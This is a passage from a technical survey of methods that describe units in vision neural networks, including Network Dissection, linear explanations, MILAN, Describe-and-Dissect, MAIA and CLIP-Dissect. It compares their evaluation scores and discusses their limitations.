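To see what they lost by replacing human annotators, La Rosa and Gilpin used both the model's masks and human masks to explain 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places, with the same ADE20k concepts. In the lowest range, the mean IoU was 0.212 with the model's masks and 0.219 with human masks. In the highest range, it was 0.079 and 0.070. The difference in the lowest range hardly matters, since the explanations there are mostly default labels. The model's higher IoU in the highest range doesn't show that its labels are more accurate, because the two IoUs are computed against different masks.

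Explanations can differ even when their scores are similar. Between the two kinds of mask, 86% of the concepts were the same in the lowest range but only 56% in the highest, where the explanations are most specific. Some disagreements are mistakes by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. Others are differences in wording, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what is probably the same kind of device. Comparing two networks by concept name would therefore require the same masks for both, just as Network Dissection requires the same list and cut-off.

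The method is more useful when no human masks exist. La Rosa and Gilpin examined 2,048 units of a ResNet-50 trained to recognize bird species in CUB, a collection of bird photographs. They wrote a concept list of species, colours and body parts. For comparison, they ran the human-mask method on ADE20k, which has few images resembling the network's training data, and got labels such as "pool table" (IoU 0.328). Pool tables may well activate the unit with that label, but this reveals little about how the unit responds to birds.

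They also asked 100 people to rate how many of an explanation's concepts met each of three criteria, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). "Aligned" concepts appear in at least some of the highlighted image regions, "precise" ones have the right level of detail, and "relevant" ones seem useful for the network's task. The third method in the table uses a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary of everyday things.

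| Network and source of masks | Aligned | Precise | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, human annotators | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes, fixed-vocabulary model | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes, open-vocabulary model | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds, human annotators (ADE20k) | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds, fixed-vocabulary model | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds, open-vocabulary model | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

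On scenes, raters found the open-vocabulary explanations about as good as those from human masks. Their biggest advantage was in relevance on birds, but much of it may come from the concept list, since any bird species, colour or part seems relevant to a bird classifier, even if it is the wrong concept for the unit. The fixed-vocabulary model scored highest for alignment on birds, probably because it often output "bird", which is hard to fault but gives almost no information about a unit in this network.

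The user can also correct the list after seeing the first results. One scene unit got the label "trade name" and related words for brands, with an IoU of 0.093, but its images seemed to show shops and shop windows. When La Rosa and Gilpin added these concepts, the search chose them and the IoU rose. They point out that the user changes only the list, so the search will still reject a concept that fits badly if a better one is available. But adding a concept also changes the masks of its neighbours on the list, because each pixel goes to the concept that fits it best. As with "vertical rails", someone also had to look at the images and think of "shop window" before the search could find it.

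### Concepts that suppress a unit

A search adds "AND NOT blue" to a unit's formula when the unit tends to be inactive on blue water in the probing dataset. The method doesn't test whether blue switches the unit off, although the word NOT suggests this. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies a stronger, causal claim. It defines a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation.

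A network can build a unit that responds most strongly when one concept is present and another is absent. The unit needs a positive input that keeps it active, for instance from a unit that detects one dog breed, and a negative weight from a unit that detects another breed. The label for the first breed is correct but incomplete, because no single positive label can also describe the effect of the second.

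To test how common this is, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated each unit most strongly and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. They averaged the activations over the units in the last layer before the classifier.

| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating for the unit | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating for the unit | 0.94 | 0.03 |

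The least activating patches reduced activity far more than random ones. This is good evidence of suppression, since the rest of the image, including whatever had activated the unit, was still largely visible. In the ResNet-50, individual channels for one class were often suppressed by features of a similar class. For example, one channel responded to border collies and was less active when features of Leonbergers were present.

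Patches showing the concepts that formulas exclude had no such effect. Among the VGG19 units whose formula contained a NOT, the mean activation was 2.53 with a random patch and 2.51 with a patch of the excluded concept. The formulas may still be correct, because a blue patch in the corner of a photograph has no bearing on whether the unit is active on blue water elsewhere in it. But reading "AND NOT blue" as "blue suppresses this unit" would require a further experiment.

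The experiment produces image patches, so someone still has to put the suppressing concept into words. A one-hot concept vector cannot include that concept alongside the one that activates the unit. Free text can, as in "responds to border collies and is suppressed by Leonbergers", and a weighted sum could do so by giving the suppressing concept a negative weight.

### How much the top activations matter

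Linear explanations, like the five activation ranges, are meant to address a limitation of most methods, which describe only the images that activate a unit most. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a unit's effect those images account for. They set one unit of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to zero, recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and its loss (a measure of its error) on each of the 50,000 validation images, and averaged the two changes. They repeated this for every unit, ranked the images by activation, and calculated what share of the total change, ignoring its sign, came from the most activating images.

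| Highest-activating images | Share of the unit's effect |
|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.258% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.52% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10.2% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77.5% |

MILAN uses only the top 15 images, and CLIP-Dissect in its usual setting uses the top 100. Each of the top 15 has more than eight times the effect of an average image, but together they account for only about 1/400 of the total effect. An explanation could therefore describe those 15 images perfectly and still leave out nearly everything the unit does.

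This finding is convincing evidence against relying on the top images alone, but the measure adds up the size of every change in loss, including small changes that don't affect the network's answer. Thousands of these can outweigh a few large ones, so the percentages may understate how much the top images matter to someone who wants to know when a unit decides the outcome.

Unit 136 in the last convolutional block responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds mostly to dogs and similar animals. The other methods that Oikarinen and Weng compared describe only the snow and skiing.

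### Fitting a weighted sum

A linear explanation predicts the activation itself, so it needs no threshold and can include both snow and dogs. The method uses the table P, which gives the probability that each concept is in each image, and the vector q of the unit's activations. The goal is a weight vector w, with one entry per concept, that makes wᵀP as close to q as possible while using few concepts. Oikarinen and Weng find w in two steps, using 70% of the probing images for fitting and 10% for validation.

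The first step minimizes

‖wᵀP − qᵀ‖² + λ(0.005‖w‖₂² + 0.99‖w‖₁).

The first term is the squared prediction error, and ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, pushes most weights to exactly zero. The strength of this push depends on λ. They found it hard to get down to around five concepts with this penalty alone, so the second step is a greedy search:

1. Take the 10 unused concepts with the highest weights in w.
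2. Add each of them in turn to the concepts already chosen, and refit the weights without a penalty.
3. Keep the one that gives the highest correlation with the real activations on the validation images, provided that the correlation rises by more than 0.02.
4. Repeat until no concept helps enough or the explanation has 10 concepts.

The 0.02 rule addresses the earlier concern about length more directly than a fixed maximum does. Each concept must improve predictions on images that weren't used to fit the weights, so simple units get short explanations. The label-based explanation for unit 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled, while the explanation for a unit in a vision transformer (a network that divides the image into patches instead of sliding filters across it) has only one concept.

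The choice of list matters here too. Oikarinen and Weng used SigLIP to fill in the table and compared three lists on the ResNet-50. Their own list of 8,438 concepts, made up of class names, Broden labels and common nouns, gave an average correlation of 0.377. The 1,000 ImageNet class names gave 0.338, and the 20,000 most common English words gave 0.356. The longest list may have done worse than their own because it lacks many of the precise class names.

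The weights could be negative, which would let them represent suppression, but the search only considers concepts with the highest weights. Hesse and colleagues also point out that it works on activations after the ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero. A concept that suppresses the unit then looks the same as one that has no effect on it.

### Simulation puts labels and text under one score

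Oikarinen and Weng were the first to carry out simulation for whole explanations of vision units, following earlier work on language models. The simulator is a second SigLIP model, different from the one that fills in P. For each image x in the remaining 20% of the probing dataset, it estimates the probability of each concept in the explanation. The predicted activation is the weighted sum

s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …

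A single text label is an explanation of length one with weight 1, so s(x) is the probability that the text fits the image. The simulator isn't limited to a list of concepts, so the text can be a listed concept or a whole MILAN description, and the same score works for both formats.

They compare the predictions with the real activations in two ways. The first is correlation, which ignores scale, so giving a single label the weight 1 instead of 5 makes no difference. The second is ablation scoring, which replaces the unit's activation in the network with the rescaled prediction and measures how much the loss changes on each image. A score of 1 means the replacement doesn't change the loss, and 0 means it does no better than always using the unit's average activation.

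| Score and network | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Linear (Label) | Linear (SigLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, ResNet-50 | 0.124 | 0.092 | 0.187 | 0.292 | 0.377 |
| Correlation, ResNet-18 (Places) | 0.204 | 0.156 | 0.221 | 0.339 | 0.437 |
| Correlation, ViT-B/16 | – | – | 0.172 | 0.324 | 0.349 |
| Correlation, ViT-L/32 | – | – | 0.055 | 0.188 | 0.218 |
| Ablation, ResNet-50 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.043 | 0.073 |

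Linear explanations score highest on every network, but having several concepts is only part of the reason. On ViT-L/32, a vision transformer, they contain about 1.5 concepts on average and still score more than three times as high as CLIP-Dissect's single labels. Much of that gain must come from choosing concepts that fit the whole range of activations, which a single-label method could also do. On the ResNet-50, the label-based explanations have 4.4 concepts on average. Each concept after the first had to raise the validation correlation by more than 0.02, so the extra concepts add at least 0.07, and possibly more.

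MILAN's low scores are also weak evidence against free text in general. MILAN describes the regions that most activate a unit in 15 images, while the test scores predictions across whole images and all levels of activation. The simulator must turn a phrase into one probability, and Oikarinen and Weng calibrated it on the names of ImageNet classes. A free-text description written for the full range of activations might do much better.

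The similarity between the two SigLIP models could have favoured the explanations that use SigLIP, so Oikarinen and Weng repeated the test with a CLIP model as the simulator. On the ResNet-50, the correlation for these explanations fell from 0.377 to 0.296, the largest drop of any method. It was still the highest, ahead of 0.255 for the label-based version and 0.173 for CLIP-Dissect, so the similarity explains only part of their lead.

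Even the best ablation score, 0.073, is close to the score that the average activation alone would get. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many units have no simple explanation and suggest applying the method to sparse autoencoder features. The method also ignores where in the image a concept appears, which matters more in lower layers. In the first block of the ResNet-50, the SigLIP version's average correlation was only 0.231.

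### Reading and comparing weighted sums

The higher scores come with explanations that are harder to read. For one ResNet-50 unit, Network Dissection gives "screen", CLIP-Dissect gives "aquarium" and MILAN gives "Digital signs and fire signs". The two linear explanations are weighted sums of five concepts each:

| Linear (Label) | Weight | Linear (SigLIP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| coral reef | 2.41 | fluorescent | 5.43 |
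| coelenterate | 2.01 | diving | 4.86 |
| digital clock | 1.85 | aquarium | 4.35 |
| fish | 1.19 | darkness | 4.00 |
| invertebrate | 0.42 | digital clock | 3.36 |

Each short explanation covers only part of what the unit responds to, while both sums include the underwater scenes and the clocks. But a reader has to work out what these things have in common, which may be bright shapes against a dark background. The sums come close with "fluorescent" and "darkness", but a person writing freely could state the idea directly.

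Although the two sums describe the same unit, they also have only "digital clock" in common, and that concept's weight is almost twice as high in the second. Oikarinen and Weng found that the SigLIP version often gives higher weights, probably because the table's values differ between SigLIP and the human labels. A weight of 3.36 from one source therefore can't be compared directly with 1.85 from the other.

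With the same list and the same source, weight vectors can show that a unit for snow and dogs is partly similar to a unit for dogs, which one-hot vectors can't. But "aquarium" and "coral reef" are still unrelated entries in the vectors, so it is safer to compare the activations that two explanations predict on the same images.

However, counting units by concept becomes less clear-cut, because someone first has to decide whether unit 136 is a dog unit, a snow unit or both, and how large a weight must be to count.

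## MILAN, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA: free-text descriptions

Free-text methods automate the step from a formula such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" to a phrase such as "vertical rails". A model takes the images that activate a unit and writes a phrase describing what they have in common.

### How MILAN chooses a description

MILAN starts with a set E of the 15 images that activate a unit most, each with a mask highlighting the regions where the unit is most active. An ordinary captioning model describes one whole image at a time, but MILAN has to describe in a single phrase what the highlighted regions of all 15 images share, so it required new training data. For each of about 20,000 units from seven networks, three crowdworkers looked at the masked images and each summarized the highlighted regions in one sentence. The resulting dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, has about 60,000 descriptions.

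Two models learn from these descriptions. A captioning model estimates p(d|E), the probability that a person would describe E with the text d. A language model that sees only the text estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use d for any unit at all. MILAN looks for the text that maximizes

log p(d|E) − log p(d).

The second term penalizes vague text, because a phrase that suits many units has a high p(d). Suppose people would describe a unit's regions as "objects" with probability 0.02 and as "splashes of water" with probability 0.01. A captioning model alone would choose "objects". But if people use "objects" for 2% of all units, the phrase is no more likely for this unit than for any other, and its score is log(0.02/0.02) = 0. If they use "splashes of water" for only 0.01% of units, its score is log(0.01/0.0001), or about 4.6, so MILAN selects it.

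In practice, the full penalty produced clumsy text because it also discourages common words such as "the". MILAN therefore multiplies the second term by 0.2. In the example, "splashes of water" still scores higher, at −2.8 against −3.1 for "objects". MILAN also scores only 50 candidates to which the captioning model assigns high probability. Any string of words is possible in principle, but MILAN can't choose a good description that the captioning model never generates.

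### What MILAN can express and what it misses

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* gives the description "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". No short list of concepts would include this. The operators AND, OR and NOT can't build it from "top", "boundary" and "horizontal object" because they can't express that one thing is the upper edge of another. Even "splashes of water" has no clear equivalent in the concept sets of Network Dissection or Compositional Explanations.

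In its developers' tests on units outside the training data, MILAN wrote over 51,000 descriptions using only 1,002 distinct words, fewer than the number of concepts in Broden. Its descriptions averaged 2.7 words, while the human ones averaged 4.5 and used about 4,600 distinct words. MILAN's advantage over a fixed list of concepts therefore comes mostly from combining words.

Some of MILAN's descriptions are incomplete or wrong. For the unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, MILAN's description omitted the cupcakes, although free text could easily have included both. For another unit, a person wrote "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", while MILAN generated "Noodle dishes". MILAN's description of a unit for sea life was "Similar color patterns".

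These failures are harder to notice than a missing label from Network Dissection. MILAN always returns its best candidate, so a wrong description such as "Noodle dishes" looks as definite as a correct one.

### Scoring text against human text

MILAN's developers scored its descriptions by their similarity to the human descriptions of the same units in MILANNOTATIONS. They used BERTScore, which compares a language model's representations of the words in two texts, so different words with similar meanings count as a partial match. When testing MILAN on a network in the table, they left that network out of the training data. "Captioning only" means MILAN without the penalty for vague text, and the last column shows how well the annotators agreed with each other.

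| Network | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Captioning only | MILAN | Between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, Places | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

MILAN scores highest on every network, but the measure favours text worded like the annotations, and MILAN was trained on annotations. The near-zero scores for Compositional Explanations suggest that wording may matter a lot. Its formulas had a higher IoU than single labels but score far below single labels here. MILAN's developers attribute this to a smaller vocabulary and the complexity of the formulas, but a formula with AND and OR is also unlike anything an annotator would write.

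The last column is more worrying because MILAN's descriptions resemble the annotations more than the annotations resemble each other, although the comparison is rough because the two scores may combine the three annotations differently. Annotators can describe the same unit differently without any of them being wrong. For one ResNet-152 unit, the three descriptions were "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". A method that produced any one of these would score poorly against the other two.

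### One word that beats every method

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, gave every unit the same description, "depictions", and compared this with MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and their own free-text method, Describe-and-Dissect. To limit noise, they used only 103 units of a ResNet-152 for which at least two of the three annotations were similar. Besides BERTScore, they measured the similarity of text vectors from CLIP and from MPNet, a language model for comparing sentences.

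| Similarity to annotations | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect | "depictions" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.770 | 0.739 | 0.777 | 0.786 |
| MPNet | 0.139 | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.250 |
| BERTScore | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.849 | 0.854 |

"Depictions" had the highest average on all three measures. It also scored highest in each layer, except that Describe-and-Dissect was slightly ahead on CLIP similarity and BERTScore in the last one. (These BERTScores are on a different scale from MILAN's, probably because MILAN's developers rescaled theirs.) Bai and colleagues explain that when annotations differ widely, a generic text is the closest to all of them.

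Describing every unit with the same word gives no information about any of them. If a measure ranks that word first, a higher score on the measure is poor evidence that one method describes units better than another. This undermines MILAN's lead over Network Dissection in the earlier table, because MILAN's baselines didn't include a constant description. Similarity still reflects some content, since the penalty for vague text raised MILAN's score on all four networks.

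The result isn't evidence against free text itself, because "depictions" also beat the labels that CLIP-Dissect picks from a list. A different kind of test, such as simulation, would show that the word is a poor explanation. "Depictions" would fit every image about equally well, so predictions based on it couldn't follow the unit's activations.

### Describe-and-Dissect

Describe-and-Dissect needs no human descriptions of units because it combines models that others had already trained for general use. It has three steps:

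1. Crop the most active regions out of the images that activate the unit most, and add the crops to the probing dataset. The description can then draw on both whole scenes and small details.
2. Write a caption for each of the most activating images with BLIP, an image-captioning model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, then summarizes what the captions have in common in five candidate descriptions.
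3. Generate 10 images for each candidate with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, run all 50 through the network and choose the candidate whose images do best.

To choose among the candidates, the method ranks the 50 images by how strongly they activate the unit. For each candidate, it averages the squared ranks of its five highest-ranked images. The candidate with the lowest average gets a weight of 4, the next gets 3, and so on down to 0. The method then multiplies each weight by the average CLIP similarity between the candidate's images and the images that originally activated the unit. A candidate in second place can win only if its average similarity is at least a third higher than that of the candidate in first place.

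The last step again chooses from a list, but the list has only five entries, which GPT-3.5 wrote for this unit. This step helps rule out coincidences in the probing dataset. If most of the top images happen to show people outdoors, GPT-3.5 may propose "outdoor scenes", but new outdoor images won't activate a unit that responds to hats. The step can't help if none of the five candidates mentions hats.

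Human raters gave the full method an average of 3.97 out of 5, compared with 3.84 when Bai and colleagues used the first candidate. Most of the quality therefore comes from the first two steps.

The summary in step 2 also explains some failures. GPT-3.5 has to give a label of one to five words that covers most of the captions. If a unit responds to unrelated things, they may share only a generic feature, and one such unit got the label "patterned items". Bai and colleagues also tried a version that keeps several of the five candidates if their texts are different enough. And since GPT-3.5 gets only the captions, a visual detail missing from BLIP's captions can't appear in the description. For example, a unit that seemed to respond to animal ears got a more general label that didn't include ears.

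### Comparing it with labels from a list

Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare Describe-and-Dissect with MILAN and two list-based methods. The study used 800 units from a ResNet-50 and 200 from a ResNet-18 trained on Places, and three crowdworkers judged each unit. Each crowdworker saw the 10 images that most activated the unit, rated each description from 1 to 5 for whether it accurately described most of them, and picked the best one.

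| Network and measure | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, mean rating | 3.14 | 3.21 | 3.67 | 4.15 |
| ResNet-50, picked as best | 12.7% | 13.3% | 23.1% | 50.9% |
| ResNet-18, mean rating | 3.33 | 3.14 | 3.52 | 4.14 |
| ResNet-18, picked as best | 12.6% | 13.3% | 19.4% | 54.7% |

Describe-and-Dissect clearly scored highest, but the table doesn't show that free text is better than labels chosen from a list. MILAN also produces free text, and it scored below CLIP-Dissect, which uses a list, on both networks and below Network Dissection on the ResNet-18.

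The design also favours Describe-and-Dissect. The method's prompt asks for a phrase that fits most of the captions, which is nearly the question the raters answered. As in the rating test for Network Dissection, raters saw only activating images, so overly broad descriptions could get full marks. Bai and colleagues also point out that they selected the images by mean activation, as CLIP-Dissect does, and that selecting by maximum activation would probably suit MILAN better. They discarded about a quarter of the responses because the description the rater picked as best wasn't among those they had rated highest.

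A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of restricting descriptions to a fixed list. Bai and colleagues used CLIP to replace each BLIP caption with the best-fitting of 20,000 common English words, and left everything else the same. They tested this on the final layer of the ResNet-50, where each unit stands for one ImageNet class and the class name is the correct description. The descriptions' average MPNet similarity to the class names fell only from 0.459 to 0.447.

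Single words should do well in this layer because each unit represents a nameable class. For intermediate layers, Bai and colleagues report that using single words noticeably limited the descriptions, but they support this with selected examples and no scores. GPT-3.5 wrote the final description in both versions, so the experiment tests the effect of giving it words instead of captions to summarize, not the effect of requiring the final explanation to be a listed word.

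### Comparing units by their descriptions

Free-text descriptions don't come from a fixed list of concepts that can be counted, so researchers compare units by the words in their descriptions or by how similar the descriptions are. MILAN's developers tested whether networks trained on ImageNet photographs with blurred faces still learn to detect faces. They searched the unit descriptions for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth" and inspected the matches by hand. They found 213 face units in networks trained on ordinary images and 142 in the same architectures trained on the blurred ones. The search misses face units that MILAN described in other words, but this affects the comparison less than the totals if the search misses a similar share in both groups.

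Searching MILAN's descriptions for keywords also helped repair a network. The network, a ResNet-18, was trained on images from 10 classes, and half the images had the correct class name written in a corner. Its accuracy on test images with random class names was 58.8%. Of the 1,024 units examined, 300 had descriptions that mentioned text, words or letters. Removing 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, whereas removing units without regard to their descriptions added less than 1 point. This is better evidence for MILAN's descriptions than their similarity to human text, because it depends on what the units do in the network. Part of the gain came from using images with random class names to decide how many units to remove, but accuracy still rose by 3.1 points when the number was chosen without them.

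Full-sentence descriptions also let researchers compare units by the grammar of their descriptions, which single labels don't allow. MILAN's developers sorted the units of a ResNet-18 this way and removed them in that order. Accuracy fell faster when they started with units whose descriptions contained many adjectives or prepositions than when they removed units at random. Units for attributes and spatial relations therefore seem especially important to the network.

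Text similarity can group descriptions that share no words. Bai and colleagues grouped units of a land-cover network if their candidate descriptions had a CLIP similarity of at least 0.8. In a separate check on 500 random pairs of final-layer ResNet-50 units, description similarity had a correlation of 0.44 with the similarity of the units' top images. Descriptions are therefore a rough guide to which units are alike, and the groups depend on the chosen threshold.

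Counting repeated descriptions can reveal a problem with the descriptions. In a network that classifies satellite images, "fishing" was the most common concept in the last block, where it described 41.65% of the units. Removing these units didn't change the accuracy for any of the 10 land-cover classes, and Bai and colleagues conclude that the units are irrelevant to the task. The units may be inactive on satellite images, in which case "fishing" would describe photographs from the general collections that Bai and colleagues had added to the probing dataset.

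### MAIA: experimenting before describing

MILAN never tests its description on new images, and Describe-and-Dissect runs one fixed test. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent that designs its own tests. It is a model that processes images and text and can write programs. MAIA forms a hypothesis about a unit, generates or edits images to test it, and revises the hypothesis based on the resulting activations. For example, if a unit seems to respond to red cars, MAIA can recolour a car and check whether the activation drops.

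Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on synthetic units that they built to respond to chosen concepts. The right description of each unit is therefore certain, which avoids the main weakness of MILANNOTATIONS, where descriptions depend on what annotators happened to notice. But every synthetic unit has a concept that someone could put into words, which may not be true of real units.

MAIA's experiments make it expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o as the agent, describing 100 units cost about $65 for a ResNet-50's last block and $116 for a vision transformer. These costs include second attempts for the roughly 10 ResNet-50 units and 20 transformer units that got no description the first time. At that rate, describing all 2,048 units in the ResNet-50 block would cost about $1,300. Three smaller open models didn't work as the agent because they failed to write working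 code, lost track of the images in long prompts or accepted only one image at a time.

### What AnyBottle uses the names for

*AnyBottle* reduces the work by naming fewer units. It builds concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that must base their predictions on a layer of interpretable concepts. Of the 8,192 features in a sparse autoencoder, it keeps only those that help reproduce an ordinary classifier's predictions. On average, it kept 34 features for a task with 10 easily distinguished classes and 447 for classifying skin lesions.

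An open-source version of MAIA then names the selected features, with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, as the agent. The agent must give a description, a short label and a confidence score, and work out whether shape, texture, colour, an object part or the background drives the activation. The label is still free text. One example in the prompt, "curved rims of cylindrical objects", is as specific as many MILAN descriptions.

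AnyBottle uses the numerical activations, not the description or the label, to select features and classify images. It names the features afterwards, for people who want to inspect the model. The paper doesn't specify whether the printed names are the descriptions or the labels, but they are probably the labels because they are short phrases, such as "erect pointed animal ear at top of head".

A wrong name therefore can't reduce the classifier's accuracy, but it can mislead someone who inspects the classifier. The agent named one feature "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although several of its top images seem to show chainsaw handles. The images didn't fit into the agent's prompt, so it started with only a written summary of the top four, and it could answer without running any experiments if the summary seemed decisive. *AnyBottle* has no score for the names of image features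 and recommends that people check them, which is feasible for a few dozen names.

### Testing whether a description predicts the unit

Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, score a description without human reference text. They give GPT-4.1 the description and new images, up to 100 that activate the unit and 100 that don't, and ask whether the concept is present in each. They then compare its answers with whether the unit is active on each image. This resembles simulation, but with yes-or-no predictions.

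Their main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers for which the unit is active) and recall (the share of active images that get a "yes"). F1 alone wouldn't rule out a description as general as "depictions". If GPT-4.1 answered "yes" for every image, precision would be 50% and recall 100%, which gives an F1 of about 67% by the usual formula. Meissen and colleagues get similar F1 scores, but their precision is around 70% in their best settings, so their descriptions distinguish active from inactive images.

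They used this score to find out which images to show a model when it writes a description. The units were mainly sparse autoencoder features for three kinds of image: computer-generated faces, tissue samples and satellite images. GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions scored in the table, which gives F1 in percent. Within each group of rows, only the named choice varies.

| Choice | Setting | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
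|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 1 | 48.2 | 64.3 | 63.4 |
| | 24 | 60.9 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| Layout | active and inactive images in two grids | 59.9 | 67.9 | 69.4 |
| | each image separate | 56.1 | 69.6 | 71.1 |
| Active images | random, above the 50th percentile | 62.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| | random, above the 80th percentile | 65.0 | 68.3 | 69.7 |
| | only the most activating | 64.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 |
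| Inactive images | none | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| | random | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| | generated counterfactuals | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

More examples helped on every dataset, but the best layout varied. Meissen and colleagues suggest that grids suit the face dataset because the faces are aligned, so the same feature appears in the same place in each picture.

The results for active images are relevant to MILAN and Describe-and-Dissect because both rely on the most activating images. For tissue and satellite images, using the most activating images was clearly worse than sampling from a wider range. One tissue feature seemed to represent pale staining, but it was most active on empty slides, which are pale but not typical of the concept. The earlier objection to top images was that they account for little of a unit's effect. Here they also led to descriptions that were worse at predicting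 whether the unit was active at all.

Inactive images can help because they show what the description should exclude, as the bear did for "animal" in the six-image example. Random inactive images improved the scores for faces and satellite images. The score for tissue improved by 0.6 points, less than the 0.9 that Meissen and colleagues consider detectable.

The generated counterfactuals are pairs of images that should differ only in the concept, such as the same face with and without glasses. They worked best for faces but did worse than using no inactive images on the other two datasets. Removing glasses from a face is straightforward, but it is unclear what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water.

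Meissen and colleagues also checked the score on known concepts, much as Shaham and colleagues did with synthetic units. They trained linear classifiers to detect labelled attributes of the faces and treated each classifier's output as a unit. The attributes' real names had an F1 of 88.2%, and the automatic descriptions reached 85.2%, or 87.5% with counterfactuals. The method can therefore come close to the right answer when a unit has a clear concept. Nobody knows the right names for the sparse autoencoder features, so their lower scores could reflect poor descriptions or features that no short description fits.

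## CLIP-Dissect: short text labels chosen from a list

CLIP-Dissect labels each unit with a word from a list, as Network Dissection does, but it needs no labelled images. Oikarinen and Weng, who later developed linear explanations, designed it to avoid labelling images pixel by pixel and to make the list easy to change. In the paper, the list is usually the 20,000 most common English words.

### How a word becomes a label

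The method has three steps:

1. Use CLIP to turn every probing image and every word on the list into a vector. Put the inner product of each image and word into a table.
2. Run the images through the network being studied, and average each channel's grid into one activation per image.
3. Compare the unit's activations with the table's values for each word, and choose the word with the highest similarity.

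The usual similarity score, SoftWPMI, first converts the table into probabilities, so that each image has a probability p(t|x) for every word t, and these add up to 1 across the list. The score for a word is then

Σ log[1 + m(x)(p(t|x) − 1)] − log p(t),

where the sum runs over the images. The weight m(x) is the estimated probability that image x shows what the unit represents. It is 0.998 for the most activating image, falls steadily to 0.97 for the 100th, and is 0 for all others.

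An image with a weight of 0 adds log 1 = 0 to the score, so only the top 100 images affect it. If a word doesn't fit an image at all, the image adds log(1 − m(x)), which is about −6.2 for the top image and −3.5 for the 100th. A poor fit therefore lowers the score more for images near the top, but no single image can rule a word out. The last term, log p(t), penalizes words that also fit the other units in the layer, much as MILAN penalizes vague text. Editing the list or examining a different set of units can therefore change a unit's label.

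CLIP-Dissect is fast because it needs no training and compares all units with the same table. It labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under 4 minutes. On the same hardware, MILAN took 55 minutes and Network Dissection took over 4 hours.

### Wording and search space

CLIP-Dissect only chooses labels from its list, although Kopf and colleagues call it "open-vocabulary" in one of their tables. CLIP can score a phrase like "grass near animals", but CLIP-Dissect can't return that phrase unless someone has added it to the list, however well it describes the unit.

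Adding every possible phrase to the list isn't practical, because even two-word phrases made from 20,000 words would give 400 million candidates. Oikarinen and Weng tried pairs made from only the 100 best single words for each unit. They found the first results promising but inconsistent.

CLIP-Dissect has less trouble with a concept missing from the images than with one missing from the list. Oikarinen and Weng labelled the output units of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 using CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with no dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect still gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because both the network and CLIP scored these pictures as slightly more heron-like than the rest. Network Dissection can't label a unit with a concept that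 appears in no image, because that concept's IoU is 0.

### Comparing labels with class names

Output units have known class names, and *CLIP-Dissect* compares labels with these names in two ways. Exact match counts a label as correct only if it is identical to the class name. Embedding similarity measures how close the embedding vectors of the label and the class name are.

If the class is "sofa", exact matching, like a comparison of one-hot vectors, treats "couch", "furniture" and "bicycle" as equally wrong. Embedding similarity should give "couch" a score close to that of an exact match, "furniture" a middling score and "bicycle" a very low one. This is fairer to synonyms, but a middling score doesn't show how a label is wrong. "Furniture" is too broad, while "armchair" names a different object, and the two could score about the same.

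Exact match also requires the class name to be on the list, so it isn't a fair measure for MILAN, which generates its own text. The next table therefore gives embedding similarities for the output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. MPNet is the sentence model that Bai and colleagues also used.

| Method | Probing images | List | CLIP similarity | MPNet similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden | Broden | 0.693 | 0.295 |
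| MILAN | ImageNet | none | 0.708 | 0.279 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | Broden | 0.739 | 0.420 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden | 20,000 words | 0.741 | 0.395 |
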